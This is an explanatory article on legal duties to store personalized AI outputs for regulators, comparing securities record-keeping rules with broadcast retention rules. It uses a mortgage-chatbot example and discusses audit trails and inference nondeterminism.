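# Record-keeping requirements for personalized AI outputs

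## What a record of a personalized AI output contains

Record-keeping requirements for personalized AI outputs are legal rules that oblige companies to store what their AI systems produce for individual people, so that a regulator or court can examine it later. A personalized output is text, a price, a ranking, an image or a decision that an AI system produces for one person, using that person's input or data. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to serve or assess people, and the provider is the organisation that develops and supplies it. One company can be both. Securities firms and broadcasters already have their own record-keeping rules. People disagree about whether AI deployers should face similar rules, and much of the disagreement is about what the records would contain.

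Suppose two customers with similar incomes ask a mortgage lender's chatbot, on the same afternoon, how long they should fix their interest rate. The chatbot recommends two years to one customer and provides a link to apply. It recommends ten years to the other and suggests talking it over with family first. The customers compare answers, one of them complains, and a regulator asks the lender why the answers differed.

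The difference has several possible causes. The customers may have worded the question differently, or the chatbot may have stored notes about one of them from an earlier conversation. The lender may have been testing a new model on half its customers. Someone may have updated the rate sheet at three o'clock. The difference may also be due to chance.

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to write requests for money advice, then gave the requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model recommended a larger share of stocks to men than to women, and in the team's simulations average wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with the men's prompts. The team then took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommended stocks came from what men and women had written,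 and one-third came from the label alone. Labels for race changed almost nothing. The researchers could not have worked out the split between wording and label from the answers alone; they needed the prompts so that they could vary them.

Without records, a regulator will find it harder to investigate a chatbot's answer than a newspaper advertisement or a television programme, which reaches everyone in the same form and which anyone can inspect without permission. Only the customer and the companies running the chatbot ever had the answer. Outsiders can probe such systems with fake accounts or recruited volunteers, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists limited visibility and unrepresentative samples among the problems. They can also build a copy of the chatbot and question it, but *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based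 Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that the copy is unlikely to match the original closely if they do not know the original's hidden instructions. Automated testing of the real website may also breach its terms of service, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Even a good outside test shows only how the system treats invented customers at the time of the test, and cannot recover what the chatbot told a real customer months earlier.

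### The parts of the record

An output record is a stored copy of a personalized output with the context needed to understand it. That context includes much more than the customer's question. The lender's software combines the question with standing instructions that the customer never sees, passages from the lender's documents and notes about the customer, then sends all of this text to the model. A chatbot's "memory" works this way too. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that the model almost never changes when somebody talks to it; the application saves notes elsewhere and supplies them again with later messages.

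The table sets out the parts for the lender's case, assuming the lender runs its own chatbot software and rents the model from a provider.

| Part | In the lender's case | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's question and the conversation so far | Deployer |
| Hidden instructions | Standing text on tone, products and forbidden topics | Deployer, plus any that the provider adds |
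| Model version | The exact model that answered | Provider; the deployer sees a name or identifier |
| Retrieved documents | The rate sheet and eligibility rules, as they stood then | Deployer |
| Stored memory | Notes on the customer from earlier conversations | Deployer |
| Settings | Controls on randomness and length, filters, test groups | Both, in part |
| Output as generated | The text that the model returned | Both |
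| Output as displayed | The text on the customer's screen, after filters and added links | Deployer |
| Time | When the request arrived and when the answer appeared | Both |
| Human edit | Any change by staff, with the name of the person who made it | Deployer |

Most of these parts correspond to a possible explanation of the two mortgage answers, and if a part is missing, investigators can't test its explanation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) works through a very similar invented case, in which a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The investigators in that case need the model version, the prompt templates, the settings and the rollout controls that determined which customers got which version. Companies often leave this information scattered across configuration files, engineering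 logs and email threads.

Stored memory is probably the easiest part of the record to overlook. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, with and without a user profile in memory, and found significantly different results in 11 of them. Those tests are not close to mortgage advice. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a closer example, in which a chatbot brought up the user's background as a retired police officer when explaining how GDP differs from GNP. Memory can also be wrong. If one of the lender's customers once asked a question on behalf of a cautious parent, the software may have recorded the customer as cautious, and the mistake would not be visible in the later question or answer.

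The record has to separate the model's text from a person's edits. *California SB 524*, as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws, requires a police agency that uses AI to write an official report to keep the first draft, the text produced by the AI alone, for as long as it keeps the report. When the governor signed the bill, EFF, a digital-rights group that had supported it, noted that the most popular product for writing police reports with AI kept no log of which text the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. Such a log is easy to include when a product is first built, but nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

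Many systems keep only an event log, an automatic list of what the system did and when, which may leave out the text of the output. The demonstration software from Ojewale and colleagues stores a hash of each request and response, a short code computed from the text. An auditor can use the hash to check whether a text that somebody else supplies is the original. Nobody can turn the hash back into the text, so it helps the regulator only if the customer saved the exact answer. The term "prompt log" is also ambiguous. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokerage firms, suggests storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. A prompt log includes the hidden instructions, memory notes and retrieved passages if "prompt" means the full text that the software sent, but not if it means only the words the customer typed.

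### Why running the model again does not bring the answer back

A record needs to include the model's answer as well as the question, even though storing only the question would be cheaper. Asking the model again when a regulator inquires can't be relied on to reproduce the answer, partly because generating it usually involves chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should give identical answers.

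The same model can answer the same request differently, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and gave 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because it rounds as it adds, a different order can slightly change the total. What a lender's customer reads can therefore depend a little on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

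Engineers can remove this effect. The Lab got 1,000 identical answers by rewriting the arithmetic routines, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. Khatchadourian and Franco are more pessimistic about large models in *LLM Output Drift* (2025). On their financial tasks, two small models gave identical answers every time, while one with 120 billion parameters reached 12.5% consistency. But they ran each condition only 16 times, and the Lab got its identical answers from a model nearly twice as large, so size is probably not the obstacle.

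A lender that rents its model can use only the reproducibility controls the provider offers. In its guide to reproducible outputs, OpenAI promises "mostly deterministic" results. Microsoft warns in its documentation that answers can vary even when the seed (a number that fixes the random draws) and the identifier of the server configuration both match. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures in AI agents, reports that the newest models may not accept a temperature setting.

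Even if the model's arithmetic were perfectly reproducible, rerunning it would be a poor substitute for storing the answer. By the time the regulator asks in November about an answer from March, the provider may have replaced the model, the lender has new rates, and the software has rewritten its notes on the customer. A faithful rerun needs every input as it stood in March. A lender that has stored all those inputs saves almost no space by leaving out the answer, which is often among the shortest items in the record.

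An investigator who has the original inputs can also change one of them, rerun the request many times and see whether the answers shift, much as Choukhmane and colleagues did with their gender labels.

### Who holds which part

When the lender rents its model from a provider, no single company has the whole record. The lender's software assembles the request, and only the lender knows what finally appeared on the screen. The provider receives a copy of the request, which it may not keep, and only the provider knows exactly which model and server configuration produced the answer. OpenAI's guide describes a "system fingerprint" that identifies this combination and changes when the company updates it. The lender can save the fingerprint but cannot see the details of the configuration it identifies. If the lender instead buys a finished chatbot as a service, it has even less of the record, and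 may hold little more than a contractual right to request it.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that each company sign references to its own logs and share a few harmless fields, such as version numbers, so that an auditor can connect the two sets of logs without seeing everything in them. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", so the duty doesn't cover logs they never receive.

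### Five duties

"Keeping records" can mean any of five legal duties, and a law may impose one without the others.

1. To create a record: the lender must set up its chatbot so that it writes down the parts in the table.
2. To keep it: a retention duty sets a minimum period, whether or not anyone has complained.
3. To preserve it on order: a court or authority instructs the lender to stop deleting particular records that may be evidence.
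4. To hand it over: the lender must give the record to the regulator, the court or the customer.
5. To delete it: a retention cap sets a maximum period, or a customer has a right to erasure.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on its Cybercrime Convention defines retention as keeping data that a system is now generating, and preservation as protecting existing data from change or loss. Preservation under the convention lasts up to 90 days, though countries may allow authorities to renew it, and the police need a further legal step to see the data. According to the report, there may be nothing to preserve, either because a company never collected the data or because data protection law required the company to destroy it before anyone realized it mattered.

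Creating a record is also distinct from keeping it, and *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, treats the two as separate questions. A rule requiring companies to keep their logs for six months has no effect on a lender whose chatbot writes no logs. Stored conversations can harm the people in them, so a duty to keep records can conflict with a duty to delete them. A law that imposes both has to specify which takes priority.

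### How much there is to store

If a very large service handled one billion text exchanges a day, at 5 kilobytes each (about 800 words of question and answer), it would produce 5 terabytes of records a day, or about 1.8 petabytes a year. A year of records would fit on roughly ninety 20-terabyte hard drives, not counting backups. The mortgage lender would need a tiny fraction of that storage.

If instructions, notes and retrieved passages bring each exchange to 100 kilobytes, the yearly total rises to about 37 petabytes. Much of this is repetition, because the same instructions and rate sheet are included in many exchanges. A company can store each version of these documents once and note the version number in the record. Khatchadourian and Franco do this with their source documents. They log the version of the collection and the passages used, so an auditor can check an answer months later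 even if the documents have changed.

Other media take more storage than text. A minute of compressed speech takes around 240 kilobytes, nearly 50 times as much as the text exchange, and a one-megabyte image takes 200 times as much as the text. Ten seconds of video at ordinary web quality take about 6 megabytes. A billion such clips a day would fill more than two exabytes a year, over a thousand times the figure for text. Cost is therefore a serious argument against storing everything for a service that generates video for each viewer, but rarely for one that generates text. The objections to storing text are mostly about what the conversations contain.

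### Four positions

Some argue that deployers should keep every output for years, as American securities firms must do with their business communications. Others would follow the model of broadcasting and advertising and require only short retention or publicly searchable archives. The AI Act requires logs only for a specified set of high-risk uses. Opponents of any general mandate want deployers to delete records by default and preserve them when a court or authority orders it, as the Cybercrime Convention provides for criminal investigations.

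## The case for keeping every output for years, as securities firms must

A customer who thinks a chatbot misled her has a screenshot at best, and the deployer holds all the other records. People who favour full capture, which means keeping every output, don't want the deployer to decide which records to keep.

Most harmful outputs look ordinary when they are produced. A borrower who follows a chatbot's advice to fix her mortgage rate for two years may learn that the advice was poor only when the deal ends. The discovery lag, the time between a harmful output and an investigator's request for the record, is then at least two years. Some harms never show up in a single answer. A woman reading one recommendation from the experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues would have seen nothing odd about it, because the gender gap appears only when someone compares many answers, including those that drew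 no complaint.

A deployer that can choose which conversations to delete can keep the ones that would help it in a dispute and discard the rest. Even an honest deployer that deletes everything after 30 days will have lost the evidence before most complaints arrive. Without a retention duty, a regulator who finds records missing usually has to show that the company destroyed evidence it should have known to keep. A retention duty removes that burden by making the gap itself a violation, whatever the missing records contained. American securities law has worked this way for decades.

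### What American firms must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has separate rules for broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, and for investment advisers, which charge for advice. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker-dealer must create, such as ledgers, order tickets and customer account details. These records are required so that examiners from the SEC, the industry's self-regulatory bodies and the states can review them, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Seeks Comments on Extending Broker Record-Keeping Rules*.

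Rule 17a-4 sets the retention periods and adds messages to the list. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* covers "all communications received and copies of all communications sent" that relate to the firm's "business as such", including internal memos. A firm must keep these for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and must keep ledgers and other core records for six. A firm that stores records electronically must be able to produce any record immediately at an examiner's request, and must use either unalterable storage or a system that logs every change.

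The phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961, but the SEC has never defined it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. In 2001, however, the SEC explained that whether a firm must keep a message depends on its content and audience, not its medium. The rule therefore doesn't cover a broker's texts to her sister about dinner, so even securities firms don't have to keep everything.

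Rule 17a-4 counts sales scripts as communications, and a chatbot's hidden instructions serve much the same purpose. The rule also requires firms to keep their computer-generated reports on unusual account activity for 18 months or reproduce them promptly on request. If changes to the system have made that impossible, the firm must hand over the parameters it used to produce them. Regenerating a record instead of storing it is reasonable for a report that software calculates from fixed data, but not for a chatbot's answer.

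Rule 204-2 requires advisers to keep written communications on certain subjects, including advice given or proposed, orders to buy or sell, and movements of clients' money or securities. According to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Registered Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2013), advisers must keep these records for five years from the end of the financial year, with the latest two years' records in one of their offices.

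Firms must also supervise what they send, and FINRA requires each brokerage to run a supervisory system suited to its business. Its Rule 2210 requires a principal (a licensed supervisor) to approve most material for retail investors before the firm uses it. Messages that reach 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days count as correspondence, which a supervisor can review afterwards. A principal can hardly approve a chatbot's answers in advance when it writes a new one for each customer. In July 2026 FINRA proposed replacing advance approval with risk-based supervision, as Free Writings' *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026) describes.

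The SEC's estimates of the work involved are modest. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025) reports an average of 254 hours a year for each broker-dealer under Rule 17a-4, and PolicyRisk's *Adviser Records Roll On* (2025) about 185 hours for each adviser under Rule 204-2. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) argues that any prudent business would keep most of these records anyway, though this is more convincing for ledgers than for every email.

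### Recorded calls in the EU and UK

American brokers have no general duty to record telephone calls, but Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to record calls and keep electronic messages that relate to client orders or to the firm's own trading. The duty includes conversations meant to lead to a trade, even if no trade followed. Written notes are enough for face-to-face meetings.

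Before taking orders by phone, a firm must tell the client that it records calls. It must take reasonable steps to stop staff from doing this business on private devices it cannot record. It must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and the client can request a copy. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the duty and the same retention periods in chapter SYSC 10A of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook.

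| Regime | Communications covered | Period | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 17a-4, US broker-dealers | Messages about the firm's "business as such", including internal ones | 3 years | Immediately, if stored electronically |
| Rule 204-2, US advisers | Written messages on advice, orders and movements of client assets | 5 years from the end of the financial year | Promptly |
| MiFID II and the UK handbook | Calls and electronic messages about client orders and the firm's own trades | 5 years, up to 7 if the regulator asks | On request, to the regulator or the client |

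None of these rules covers a lender's mortgage chatbot, because an ordinary mortgage is not a security. If a duty like MiFID II's applied to AI outputs, the two customers who compared answers could at least obtain their own records.

### The cases over missing messages

From late 2021 to early 2025 the SEC penalised firms whose staff had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps, a practice known as off-channel communication. JPMorgan was the first, paying $200 million in December 2021 to the SEC and the CFTC, the derivatives regulator. In 2022, 16 firms paid a combined $1.1 billion, according to the trade news site Finance Magnates, with Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS paying $125 million each. In a later round, 26 firms paid $393 million. The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC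 Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About $71 million of that came in early fiscal 2025, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC FY25 Enforcement Results Reflect Shift in Priorities*.

The SEC usually charged firms with failing to preserve the messages, and often also with failing to supervise the people who sent them. It didn't have to show that any message concealed wrongdoing. Full capture is meant to work this way, because if regulators had to prove what a lost message contained before they could punish its loss, firms would have an incentive to lose the most incriminating ones.

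The SEC's present leadership thinks the campaign was a mistake. In the same enforcement results, published in April 2026, the agency says the cases "identified no direct investor harm" and calls them a misallocation of its resources. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because a case about a missing record rarely reveals what the record would have shown. JPMorgan acknowledged in its settlement that its failures had sometimes deprived SEC staff of timely access to evidence in other investigations. Still, the critics have a point about proportion, since $125 million is a large penalty for messages that may have been harmless. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules* reports that SIFMA, the securities industry's main lobby group, also complains that the SEC applied the rules as strict liability, regardless of firms' good-faith efforts to comply.

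The SEC may narrow these rules. In July 2026 it announced plans to amend Rule 204-2 and to clarify "business as such" in Rule 17a-4, and it labelled both plans "deregulatory", according to Sidley. The SEC's agenda gave October 2026 as the expected date for both, but Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* cautions that most practitioners don't take such dates seriously.

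Courts have been less sympathetic to the industry. In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, decided in Illinois in February 2026, the firm argued that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that some of its staff's texts had nothing to do with its securities business. It lost on this point, according to Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses*.

### Chatbots, meeting summaries and prompts

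For chatbots that talk to investors, the guidance is fairly clear. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, as quoted by the archiving company Archive Intel, calls for supervision of chatbot communications and "retention of those chat sessions" in accordance with existing rules. FINRA also tells firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. A chatbot's output may be correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on the audience. Each type requires appropriate review and retention, according to Plyler (2025) in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*.

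The rules are much less clear about what employees type into an AI tool and what it returns. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) found that, as of July, neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether these prompts and outputs are records. In February, the head of the SEC's investment management division conceded that the agency had not yet clarified which electronic communications its books-and-records rule covers, according to Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026).

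Diamond and Sheridan give arguments for and against treating a prompt as a communication. A prompt may be no more a communication than a database search or an instruction to a spreadsheet, since nobody is at the other end. On the other hand, they suggest that a prompt goes to a company whose staff may read it, and that the exchange can show how an employee reached a decision, much as an internal memo would. The second reason is better because the rule exists to preserve evidence of how a firm made its decisions. Whether an engineer at the AI company might read a prompt has little to do with why a securities regulator would want it.

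Whether a firm must keep an AI summary of a meeting depends partly on who receives it. If an adviser emails the summary to the client, it is a written communication, and the firm has to keep it if it deals with advice or orders. If the summary stays in the firm's files, it is unclear whether the firm must keep it, as with any other internal output, though a summary that circulates among a broker-dealer's staff looks a lot like the "inter-office memoranda" in Rule 17a-4. This gap is significant because FINRA's survey found summarising and extracting information to be the most common use of generative AI among its members.

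Even the settled part of the guidance covers only some of what an investigator would need. A saved chat session holds the question and the answer but not necessarily the rest of the output record, and FINRA says only that monitoring "may include" prompt logs and version tracking. An AI rule modeled on the securities rules would have to specify the missing parts to be useful.

### How far the comparison holds

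To do business, securities firms must register, have their staff pass exams, and let examiners visit to read their files. Most companies that deploy chatbots have no such examiner. A retention duty would still help after a complaint, but nobody would be checking the records for patterns that customers can't see, which is one of the main reasons for keeping everything.

Customers also share different things with AI assistants than with brokers. Someone who phones a broker in London is calling about money and hears that the firm records the call. People tell general-purpose assistants about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, often without thinking that anyone will keep a record. A rule that made companies store all of this for three or five years to catch bad financial advice would collect a vast amount of unrelated material.

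The natural reply is that the duty to keep records could apply only to regulated activity. If a bank must keep an employee's written investment advice, it should keep the same advice from its chatbot, but it would not have to keep a conversation about a divorce. Rule 204-2 already works roughly this way, since it lists the subjects it covers. The reply seems right for a chatbot that does a single job. A company that uses software for work it would otherwise give to a licensed employee has no obvious claim to lighter record-keeping.

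Regulated advice is harder to separate from the rest of a conversation with a general assistant. A user may describe a divorce, then the debts it left, and then ask whether to sell her shares. To keep only the regulated part, the software has to recognise it, and the advice may make no sense without the rest. It is also unclear who would have to keep the records. The gender gap that Choukhmane and colleagues measured was in recommendations from OpenAI's general model. A licensed adviser who gave a client the same recommendations in writing would have to keep them for five years.

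Securities firms have had trouble with a boundary of this kind even though nearly all their messages are about business. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) reports that 44% of the firms in a small informal survey had never permanently deleted communications they had judged they didn't need to keep. SIFMA blames unclear rules and the fear of penalties. If AI deployers reacted the same way, a narrow duty would in practice lead them to keep everything, including private conversations. A rule could avoid much of this by covering specific products instead of topics. It could require deployers to keep everything that a mortgage or investment chatbot produces and nothing from a general assistant. Deployers would then know what to keep, but the rule would not cover people who take their money questions to a general assistant.

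SIFMA's complaint about cost is less persuasive. Large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. That is about 7 billion a year, not the more than a trillion SIFMA calculates. Each firm's storage bill was between $80,000 and about $37 million a year. If the firm with the largest bill also kept 28 million messages a day, it paid about half a cent per message.

Even the industry's own reform plan would require firms to keep many messages to customers. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, SIFMA wants broker-dealers to retain written communications with customers, or among registered staff, when the content is substantively about the securities business. The requirement would apply only if at least one participant is someone who must register with the firm. Read literally, that excludes a conversation between a customer and a chatbot, because no registered person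 takes part. The condition made sense when only employees could write to customers. If the SEC adopts it unchanged, a firm could delete a chatbot's recommendation that it would have to keep if an employee had written it.

### Conduct that moves out of sight

The messaging cases can also be read as evidence against the whole record-keeping model. Stored chats exposed the rigging of LIBOR and of currency rates, and traders learned to be careful about what they typed on company systems. The large banks had archives, policies and compliance departments, and appeared to be meeting their duty, during the years when their staff, including supervisors, discussed business on WhatsApp. *Clients versus compliance* (Maurin, 2023) reported that after the fines, most banks banned private messaging outright and some looked for technology to monitor it. Banks can easily announce a ban, but it is hard for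 them to check whether staff follow it on phones the bank doesn't own.

This objection has much less force for personalized outputs than for bankers, because a chatbot can't move a conversation to a private phone. All its answers pass through software that the deployer runs or rents, and that software can save each one to a file as it sends it. To avoid the record, a deployer would have to tamper with its own logging, which takes a deliberate decision, and engineers would know about it.

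Staff and customers can still use channels that the firm may not record. Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who drafts a firm's procedures with his personal ChatGPT account and keeps none of the exchange. They suggest that cautious firms allow only approved tools that save prompts and responses. This is much like the banks' ban on WhatsApp and has the same weakness. A firm could also limit its chatbot to bland answers and have it invite customers to phone. In Europe the firm would have to record that call if it concerned an order for securities, but an American broker usually would not.

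## The case for short retention or public archives, as in broadcasting and advertising

British radio stations must also keep a copy of everything they broadcast, but only for 42 days. A similar rule for AI would require deployers to store every output for a few weeks, so that a regulator could check a complaint, and then let them delete it. A related proposal is modeled on online advertising, where the EU requires the largest platforms to publish the ads they carry and the names of those who paid for them, without identifying anyone who saw them. Both proposals try to avoid creating a store of private conversations that lasts for years, the first by allowing early deletion and the second by leaving out the recipients.

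### Recording everything for a few weeks

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can open an investigation itself, and it also assesses every complaint from viewers and listeners. Under Ofcom's *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards for television and radio* (2017), people should complain within 20 working days of the broadcast. If the complaint seems to raise a real issue, Ofcom can ask for the recording, and the broadcaster has five working days to send it. Radio stations keep recordings for six weeks, so if a complaint arrives at the end of the four-week limit, Ofcom has about two weeks to ask for the recording.

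People often complain to the broadcaster first. When they do, Ofcom expects the broadcaster to count the retention period from the date its final answer was due. Otherwise, a broadcaster could delay its answer until it no longer had to keep the recording.

| Country | What broadcasters must record | Basic period | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Every programme | 42 days for radio; 60 for most television; 90 for ITV1, Channel 4, Channel 5 and S4C | Runs from the broadcaster's final answer, if the complaint went there first |
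| Canada (radio) | Everything broadcast | 4 weeks | 8 weeks from the broadcast, if the regulator notifies the station in time |
| Australia | News, comment and discussion on politics and current affairs | 6 weeks | 60 days from the broadcast |

In Britain, the *Communications Act 2003* doesn't let Ofcom require television broadcasters to keep recordings for more than 90 days, or radio broadcasters for more than 42. Broadcasters may still keep them for longer. An AI law could set a similar limit, so that a regulator couldn't extend a six-week requirement to six years.

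In Canada the retention periods come from the *Radio Regulations, 1986*, which the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, enforces. An industry body, the Canadian Broadcast Standards Council (CBSC), also hears complaints. According to CBSC's *unusual circumstances spare broadcasters from breach of obligation* (2008), the council always reviews the recording before it decides, and it accepts complaints only within 28 days of the broadcast. CBSC's *Failure to Retain Logger Tapes Is Violation of Membership Requirement* describes an earlier case in which a listener objected to a host's remarks about the Governor General, but the station no longer had the tape. The panel couldn't rule on the remarks, so it found the station in breach for failing to keep the recording. It added that the remarks might well have been acceptable political comment, in which case the recording could have cleared the station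 of the listener's complaint.

Under Australia's *Broadcasting Services Act 1992*, anyone who thinks a recording is admissible as evidence in court can send the broadcaster a written notice, and the broadcaster must then keep the recording until the case ends. The notice lapses after three months if nobody sues. Under a similar rule for AI, the mortgage lender's customer could require the lender to keep the record of her conversation without asking a judge. The Act counts the longer retention period, 60 days, from the broadcast, but *Politics and current affairs on TV and radio*, a summary by the Australian regulator ACMA, counts it from the complaint. If someone complains 40 days after the broadcast, the two deadlines are 40 days apart, so an AI rule would need to state exactly when the period starts.

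Broadcasters also have to keep a recording of what was broadcast, not just what left the studio. In *Retention and production of recordings* (2022), a notice that accompanied five breach cases, Ofcom reminded stations that a recording from the studio computer doesn't count, because it may differ from what went out. A few months later, Ofcom's *Licensing Decision Revolution Radio* (2023) dealt with a station that had kept its studio feed. The station argued that the language at issue would have been harder to hear on FM, but its recording could not settle that. Similarly, a chatbot deployer that stores the model's text but not the text on the customer's screen can't show what the customer saw.

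### The American proposal of 2004

The United States considered a rule like the British one and dropped it. To protect children, federal law restricts indecent material on daytime and evening radio and television, from 6 a.m. until 10 p.m. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the restriction but doesn't monitor broadcasts. In 2004 it generally expected complainants to send a tape, a transcript or a significant excerpt. If the complaint looked serious, FCC staff asked the station for a recording, but the station might not have one.

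The FCC (2004) proposed requiring every station to record what it aired between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. and keep the recordings for a limited time, such as 60 or 90 days. It also asked whether it should then start inquiries based on vaguer complaints, since its staff could obtain the recordings themselves. Commissioner Michael Copps, who had wanted such a rule for years, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* (2004) that the FCC had been making citizens prove violations that the agency should investigate itself.

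Most broadcasters opposed the FCC's proposal to make them record and archive their programmes. Radio World's *Commenters Dispute the Proposed Requirement To Record and Archive Programming* prints extracts from the filings. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) said thousands of stations would have to store tens of millions of hours of material, much of it the same network programmes, although only one television station had faced a proposed fine for indecency in three years. It added that the FCC dismissed only about 1% of indecency complaints for lack of information. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops replied that without a tape the FCC had to rely on a listener's memory, which was unfair to both the station and the listener.

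The 1% figure may understate the effect of missing evidence because it counts complaints rather than programmes. According to Radio World's *FCC Proposes Program Recording Rules*, the FCC received 14,379 indecency complaints about 598 programmes between 2000 and 2002, and denied or dismissed 169 complaints (1.2%) for lack of a tape, transcript or excerpt. If each of the 169 concerned a different programme, missing evidence affected more than a quarter of the programmes people complained about, though the true share is lower. Famous programmes attract many complaints and somebody has usually taped them, so the percentage of complaints is a poor guide to how often a lone listener to a local station lacks evidence. The figure also leaves out people who never complained because they had no tape.

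Cost is a weaker objection now than it was for broadcasters. TV Tech's *FCC considers mandatory program recording* predicted that stations would spend thousands of dollars on tape and duplication. Storing a few weeks of text would cost a deployer much less, and it would not be paying, as stations would have been, to store the same programme as thousands of other companies.

The objection about speech is harder to dismiss. Groups representing community stations told the FCC that politicians would subpoena the recordings to investigate whether a programme was biased or had insulted an official. Congress had already imposed a similar requirement in 1973, when it made noncommercial stations with federal funding record programmes that discussed issues of public importance, keep the recordings for 60 days, and give copies to any FCC commissioner or member of the public who asked. The senator behind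 the measure wanted outsiders to be able to check whether public broadcasting was objective. A federal appeals court struck the law down in *Community-Service Broadcasting of Mid-America Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1978).

In that ruling, the majority held only that Congress had no adequate reason to burden noncommercial stations and spare commercial ones. Just two of the nine judges backed the opinion's fuller free-speech argument, which included the point that the duty applied to some subjects and not others. The FCC's 2004 proposal avoided both problems because it covered every station and every subject. An American law that made deployers keep only conversations about politics would invite the argument about subjects again. A law covering everything a mortgage chatbot produces would be safer on that point, though deployers could still raise other objections.

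The FCC never adopted the rule. The FCC's *Termination of Certain Proceedings as Dormant* (2012) closed the file eight years later, along with other inactive cases. The agency invited objections to the closures and received two comments, neither of which asked it to keep this proceeding open. Its stated reason was that closing the file would not affect its power to bring enforcement actions. That was true, but the proposal was about evidence, and the FCC still could not obtain recordings that stations had not made.

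American stations must keep a public file on political advertising. When someone asks to buy airtime for a candidate or a national political issue, the station records who asked, whether it agreed, what it charged and when the ad ran. It keeps these entries for two years, and the FCC puts them online. The file doesn't include the ad itself, which hardly matters for a broadcast because anyone can watch it. Without the file, the public couldn't see the details of the sale.

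An equivalent file for AI would list who pays a deployer to recommend a product, and how much. It would contain nothing about customers and cost very little. It might show why the lender's chatbot favoured one mortgage over another, if a commission was the reason, but neither customer could use it to find out what the chatbot had told the other.

### One witness instead of thousands

Complaint-led oversight works in broadcasting because so many people see the same thing. In the year to March 2026, Ofcom received 65,968 complaints about 8,544 cases, an average of nearly eight per case. It referred 28 of the cases for investigation, and the investigations that ended that year found 14 breaches. Most complaints lead to no action. The Independent's *More than half of ITV complaints were about one show* reports that the show was *Love Island* and that Ofcom rejected all of those complaints in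 the first eight months of 2025. But if one viewer in 10,000 notices a problem and complains, Ofcom will receive roughly 100 complaints about a programme with a million viewers.

Usually only one person sees a personalized output, and she may be happy with it. The lender's two customers discovered that their answers differed only by comparing them. Most customers won't do that, and they can't complain within 20 working days about a difference they don't know exists. If advice to fix a rate for two years turns out badly, a deployer following the broadcasting model will have deleted the record about 22 months before the deal ends.

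Some harms are obvious at once, such as when a chatbot insults a customer, quotes her a price the company then refuses to honour, or tells her to stop taking a medicine her doctor prescribed. For these harms, keeping records for a few weeks may well be enough. The customer may also have her own copy, because many chatbots show users their past conversations. The deployer's record would add the hidden instructions and the stored notes about her, which she has never seen.

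A regulator could also check before anyone complains, by asking the lender for everything its chatbot told customers in the past six weeks and comparing the answers, as Choukhmane and colleagues compared recommendations to men and women. Repeating this a few times a year would probably catch a lasting pattern, even though each record is kept only briefly. Short retention is much weaker without such inspections, since the records would mainly help people who already know that something went wrong. But inspections would miss a two-week problem in spring if the regulator first asked for records in autumn.

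### How hidden ads led to public archives

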